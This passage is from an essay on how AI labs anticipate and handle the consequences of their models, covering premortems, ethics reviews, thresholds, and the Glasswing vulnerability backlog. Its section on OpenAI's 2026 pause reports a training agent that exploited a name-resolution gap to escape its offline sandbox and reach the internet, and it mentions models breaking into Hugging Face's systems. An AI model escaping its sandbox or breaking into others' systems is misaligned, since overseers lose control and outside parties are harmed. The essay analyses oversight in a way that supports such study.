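A premortem also can't supply knowledge that nobody in the room has. Suppose that each of six engineers has a 10% chance of naming a certain consequence, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them names it is

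1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

In an invented example, a premortem raises each person's chance of foreseeing a consequence to 13%, which raises the group's chance to 57%. If the team skips the premortem and invites one outsider with a 50% chance, such as a teacher who knows what students do with homework, the group's chance rises to 73%. The example suggests that who takes part may matter more than the technique.

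A premortem usually asks people to assume their project has failed and explain why, but a lab's trouble may start when it succeeds. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone could have asked its staff to assume it had 100 million users and explain why people outside the company were annoyed. They would probably have thought of students using it to write essays, which was already on OpenAI's list of misuses. This version seems worth an afternoon of staff time, although it lacks even the modest evidence that supports the usual premortem.

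To fill the list, Andrews suggests looking for an earlier technology that resembles the new one, studying how people's habits would have to change, or projecting what happens when everybody uses it. He adds that the right people have to have the discussion while they can still affect the design.

Researchers rarely do any of this unprompted. For *"That's important, but..."* (2023), Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists about the unintended consequences of their work. Most thought these consequences were important, but few made a habit of considering them. They had no set procedure for doing so, and publishing quickly helped their careers.

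In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Out of more than 9,000 submissions, the organisers sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. The following year they replaced the requirement with a checklist. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that authors had needed clearer guidance and better incentives. Researchers also wrote the statement when they submitted a finished paper, which was too late to change the project.

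Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier, while researchers can still change their plans. Applicants to a large AI grant programme must describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them, then discuss their answer with a panel from several disciplines before they receive the money. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, so the true figure for that 58% could be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and researchers may be generous about a panel that controls their funding. Nobody has shown that the projects did less harm as a result.

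An AI lab could copy this fairly directly by making computing power for a large training run depend on a similar review. The panel would need people from outside the lab, for the same reason the premortem needs the teacher.

### Getting warnings to someone who can act

Labs could assign one person to work out what follows if the next model succeeds and give them a budget to prepare for it, though keeping that person is harder than appointing them.

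OpenAI has appointed such people before. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Another team had a job very close to the one described here, advising the company on whether it and the world were ready for human-level AI. OpenAI disbanded that team in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left, writing that neither the company nor the world was ready.

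Google's external council on AI ethics was even shorter-lived. Google announced it in 2019 and cancelled it about a week later, after employees objected to one of the members. These cases show that an owner who depends on the chief executive for staff and computers can lose both quickly, though they don't show that the teams' advice was good or that a surviving team would have changed much. The Human Genome Project's ethics programme had a similar weakness, but it at least had a fixed share of the budget.

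A more direct route to the top should also help. In the earlier example, where each manager passes on half of the warnings, cutting four handovers to one would raise a warning's chance of reaching the top from 6% to 50%. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a short route. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards for dangerous models, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Because the leadership can reject the recommendations, a warning that reaches it may still not be acted on.

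The person giving the warning also needs some protection. In May 2024 Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI had to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company soon dropped the terms. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the rules for AI, including whistleblower protection, independent verification of safety claims and the power to stop a dangerous system.

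Outside reviewers can say things that employees can't, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's risk report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. This is better than sending reviewers a finished report, because embedded evaluators can see what the company left out. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic could presumably end it.

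### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI was training on a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the system that translates website names into addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

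OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and most use of them with tools, until 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

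The incident was also an early test of *safety cases*, structured arguments with supporting evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case for the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it.

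Writing down the safety case's assumptions probably made the failure so easy to locate. NASA's engineers had no comparable written assumption about cold weather that a single launch could contradict. But OpenAI both wrote and judged the case, and an outsider might have asked about the naming system beforehand. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult.

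In November the company set out its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026). It now trains its most capable models without an internet connection and has its strongest models try to break out, to find weaknesses. Each model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That alone would not have helped much in September if people spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do. But OpenAI has also made the stop automatic when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to make a decision in the first few minutes.

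Any employee can also propose that the company disclose an incident, and the senior safety group settles disagreements. These are sensible answers to the problem of lost warnings, but they came after the Hugging Face break-in and deal mainly with models that misbehave. A model that overwhelmed a journal's editors with papers by doing exactly what its users asked would pass every one of these reviews.

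### Restraint and competition

A lab that pauses alone loses time to its rivals. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, which would use up most of a one-month lead. Safeguards also take computing power, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives some idea of how much. If monitoring takes a fifth of a lab's computing power, a rival with the same chips and no monitoring has 25% more left for research (1/0.8 = 1.25).

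When OpenAI announced its summer pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This may well have been true, but every lab can believe the same of itself, and then none will join the lab that pauses. In September, Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) suggests that such a pause might be difficult to agree on. Competitors who agree to slow down may also have to worry about antitrust law.

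Amodei is more hopeful about competition. He argues that good practices spread because labs compete for staff, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is plausible for practices that are visible and easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report. It seems less likely to work for a long pause, which would require a lab to give up much more, and Amodei now wants laws that would limit the pace of development for everyone.

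OpenAI has reached a similar position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its proposal that all labs should have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. OpenAI did not say what those levels should be. A law requiring this would change the incentives that defeated Szilard in 1939, because a lab that ignored it would face a penalty and its rivals would know this. But governments have to want such a law, and President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Even if the United States passed one, it would not bind labs in other countries.

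### Advance notice to those affected

A lab that can't stop a consequence may still be able to warn people about it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the mathematics itself is weak, a software update can't fix the problem, and people have to switch to different methods.

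The companies told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no methods of attack, restricted access to the findings, and added safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. They also brought forward their own switch to newer cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, eight technology companies had promised in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) to help others make the same switch.

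This is roughly what Szilard wanted, with the dangerous details private and the right officials informed. It was much easier to arrange than in 1939 because only two companies had to agree, both already had a reason to keep quiet, and a safe alternative existed. That alternative was the American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography, which were developed for a different threat but happen not to share the weaknesses. Without them, everyone would have had early notice of a problem they couldn't fix.

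Even a careful warning that a weakness exists gives other laboratories a reason to look for it. The companies reply that others are doing the same research, and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. That is a good reason to tell defenders quickly. Outsiders cannot check whether the companies did, because they say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but have withheld the exact dates. It will also take months to learn whether hospitals and small firms manage to switch in time.

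Discussing most consequences of a new model requires much less secrecy than this. A lab could tell schools, journals or courts a few months in advance what a model will be able to do, and ask what they would need. The warning might be wrong, but giving it would take very little effort.

### Finding out as early as possible

If nobody can foresee a consequence, the best a lab can do is discover it while it is small. Labs do this by releasing a model in stages, watching what happens, and deciding in advance what would make them stop. Collingridge similarly advised choosing technologies that people can correct later.

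An internal trial can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for a long time. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. This is good evidence that staged release can work, at least for a model's own misbehaviour.

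A small trial is worse at finding rare harms. Suppose that a model seriously harms one user in 10,000. The chance that a trial with 1,000 users includes even one case is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 10%.

An effect that occurs in one user in 10,000 might not appear in a small trial, but it would produce about 10,000 cases after release to 100 million people. Some effects don't exist on a small scale. A thousand researchers with a better writing tool would have little effect on arXiv, so even careful monitoring of them wouldn't show what widespread use would do to it. A trial can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's did with the flattering GPT-4o update. So monitoring has to continue after release and include people who don't use the product.

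Thresholds address a different weakness, which is that a lab under pressure can always find a reason to continue. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that labs' policies commonly include conditions for halting development and a timetable for testing. A threshold of this kind contributed to OpenAI's summer pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might be "Critical", the company's highest level of cybersecurity danger. OpenAI's policy had already committed it to pausing at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

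OpenAI did pause, which counts in favour of thresholds. It also said at the time that it was rewriting the policy, and Astra was on sale by 11 September. The company may simply have got its safeguards ready quickly. But the people who interpret the threshold, and can rewrite it, would lose money by stopping, so outsiders have reason to ask what changed between August and September.

### A threshold that counts forecasts

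Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A 2025 version set it at two years of progress in one year, measured at the average pace from 2018 to 2024. The company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

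Acting on forecasts makes a large difference when preparation is slow. Suppose that new safeguards take six months to build, and that AI will double the pace of research in April. A lab that waits to observe the doubling starts building in April and finishes in October, so it works at twice the speed for six months without the safeguards. A lab that starts in November, based on a forecast, finishes in May and goes only one month without them. This partly avoids the Collingridge dilemma, because the lab acts before the effect is established.

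Forecasts are easier to dispute than measurements. A company that would rather not meet its threshold can lower its forecast slightly, and nobody can prove it wrong until later. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold five days after METR published its own assessment of the acceleration. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to be frank about its risks. These facts don't prove that outside pressure led to the declaration, but a lab without an outside assessment or a share sale would have found it easier to wait.

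A threshold's value depends on what the company has to do once it meets the threshold, and on whether anyone can make the company do it, because meeting a threshold doesn't slow anything down by itself.

### A backlog somebody could have predicted

Project Glasswing shows how people can foresee a consequence with little more than subtraction. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its AI models. Much of this software is open source, so anyone can read the code, and small groups of volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic reports flaws to these maintainers and keeps a public ledger of what it has found.

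The security company VulnCheck went through the ledger in November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports its count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The share fixed is therefore

217/(217 + 4,866) ≈ 0.043, or about 4%.

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its dashboard, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. That seems the fairer measure of how many flaws people have fixed. He also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has some interest in the argument.

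Either way, the backlog is growing. On 22 May the same dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quotes, showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, so 1,499 were waiting. By 2 November there were 4,458. If *B*₀ flaws are waiting at the start, and Anthropic reports *r* a week while maintainers fix *f*, the number waiting after *t* weeks is

*B*₀ + (*r* − *f*)*t*.

Over those five months, *r* averaged about 149 a week and *f* about 23, so the backlog grew by around 126 a week. If maintainers had fixed flaws twice as fast, it would still have grown by over 100 a week. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog at the same speed.

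Before starting, Anthropic could have asked some maintainers how many extra flaws they could check and fix. An optimistic answer might have been one every two months per project. At that rate, the 680 projects that have now received reports could handle 340 a month, but 149 reports a week is about 650 a month. Anthropic could therefore have predicted the backlog before sending the first report, even with an estimate more than three times what maintainers actually managed.

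Anthropic foresaw the general problem but did not match the number of reports to the people available to handle them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company is anticipating problems from the "pace and scale" of AI tools. According to *About this dashboard* (Anthropic), its staff consider how serious a flaw is and how busy the maintainers are before contacting them. Some maintainers still asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes, according to an account on longform.social.

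It has several reasonable points in its defence. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the reports are recent. The ledger also omits companies such as Microsoft, which use the same models on their own software. Outside security firms judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they checked to be genuine, although this counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. Most importantly, the flaws already existed, and leaving them unfound would not protect anyone if an attacker had a similar model. It is still better to know about them, even if the list is long, provided that the serious ones come first and the list doesn't leak.

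Anthropic also has a backlog. By October it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck. Anthropic therefore let maintainers sign up for reports that no person had reviewed, which shifts some of this backlog to them. The company seems to know this, because Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with the serious reports they receive.

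According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), there were 34 published reports of flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's makers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess. One project's experience may not be typical, but volunteers have to spend time checking even the false reports.

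Having AI write the fixes may eventually be the right solution. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two AI models on six serious flaws in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but somebody will still have to check their work. In the meantime, Anthropic could pay engineers to help maintainers, or limit the reports it sends each project to what that project can handle.

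### Delay, false alarms and empty reviews

All these measures take time. A premortem takes an afternoon, while the Asilomar moratorium held up some experiments for about seven months. Delaying a useful model also harms people who are hard to identify, such as patients who would have been diagnosed earlier. This is a reason to use the quick measures freely and keep those that cause long delays for large dangers. It also makes thresholds more attractive than a general policy of going slowly.

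False alarms can weaken monitoring even when the software is good. Suppose a lab's agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten of which are dangerous. The monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff receive about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones, so about 1% of alarms are real. After a few weeks, a reasonable person will start closing alarms without checking them carefully. The lab can hire more people, or make the monitor less sensitive and miss some dangerous tasks. It can also have the software stop a flagged task before anyone reviews it, as OpenAI now does for internet access, but this makes sense only if stopping a harmless task does little harm.

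A review can also become a form that people fill in without much thought. An AI researcher can write that a paper has no foreseeable harms as easily as internet engineers wrote that they had not discussed security. The risk is greater when reviews are compulsory, because the people who least want to do them still have to submit something.

Labs could make it easier to tell whether their reviews work by publishing how often a review changed a plan. OpenAI, for instance, could report how many of its safety group's recommendations the leadership has rejected and how many models the group has held back. Few changes could mean that the teams prepare well, but a review that hasn't delayed or altered anything in several years probably has little effect.
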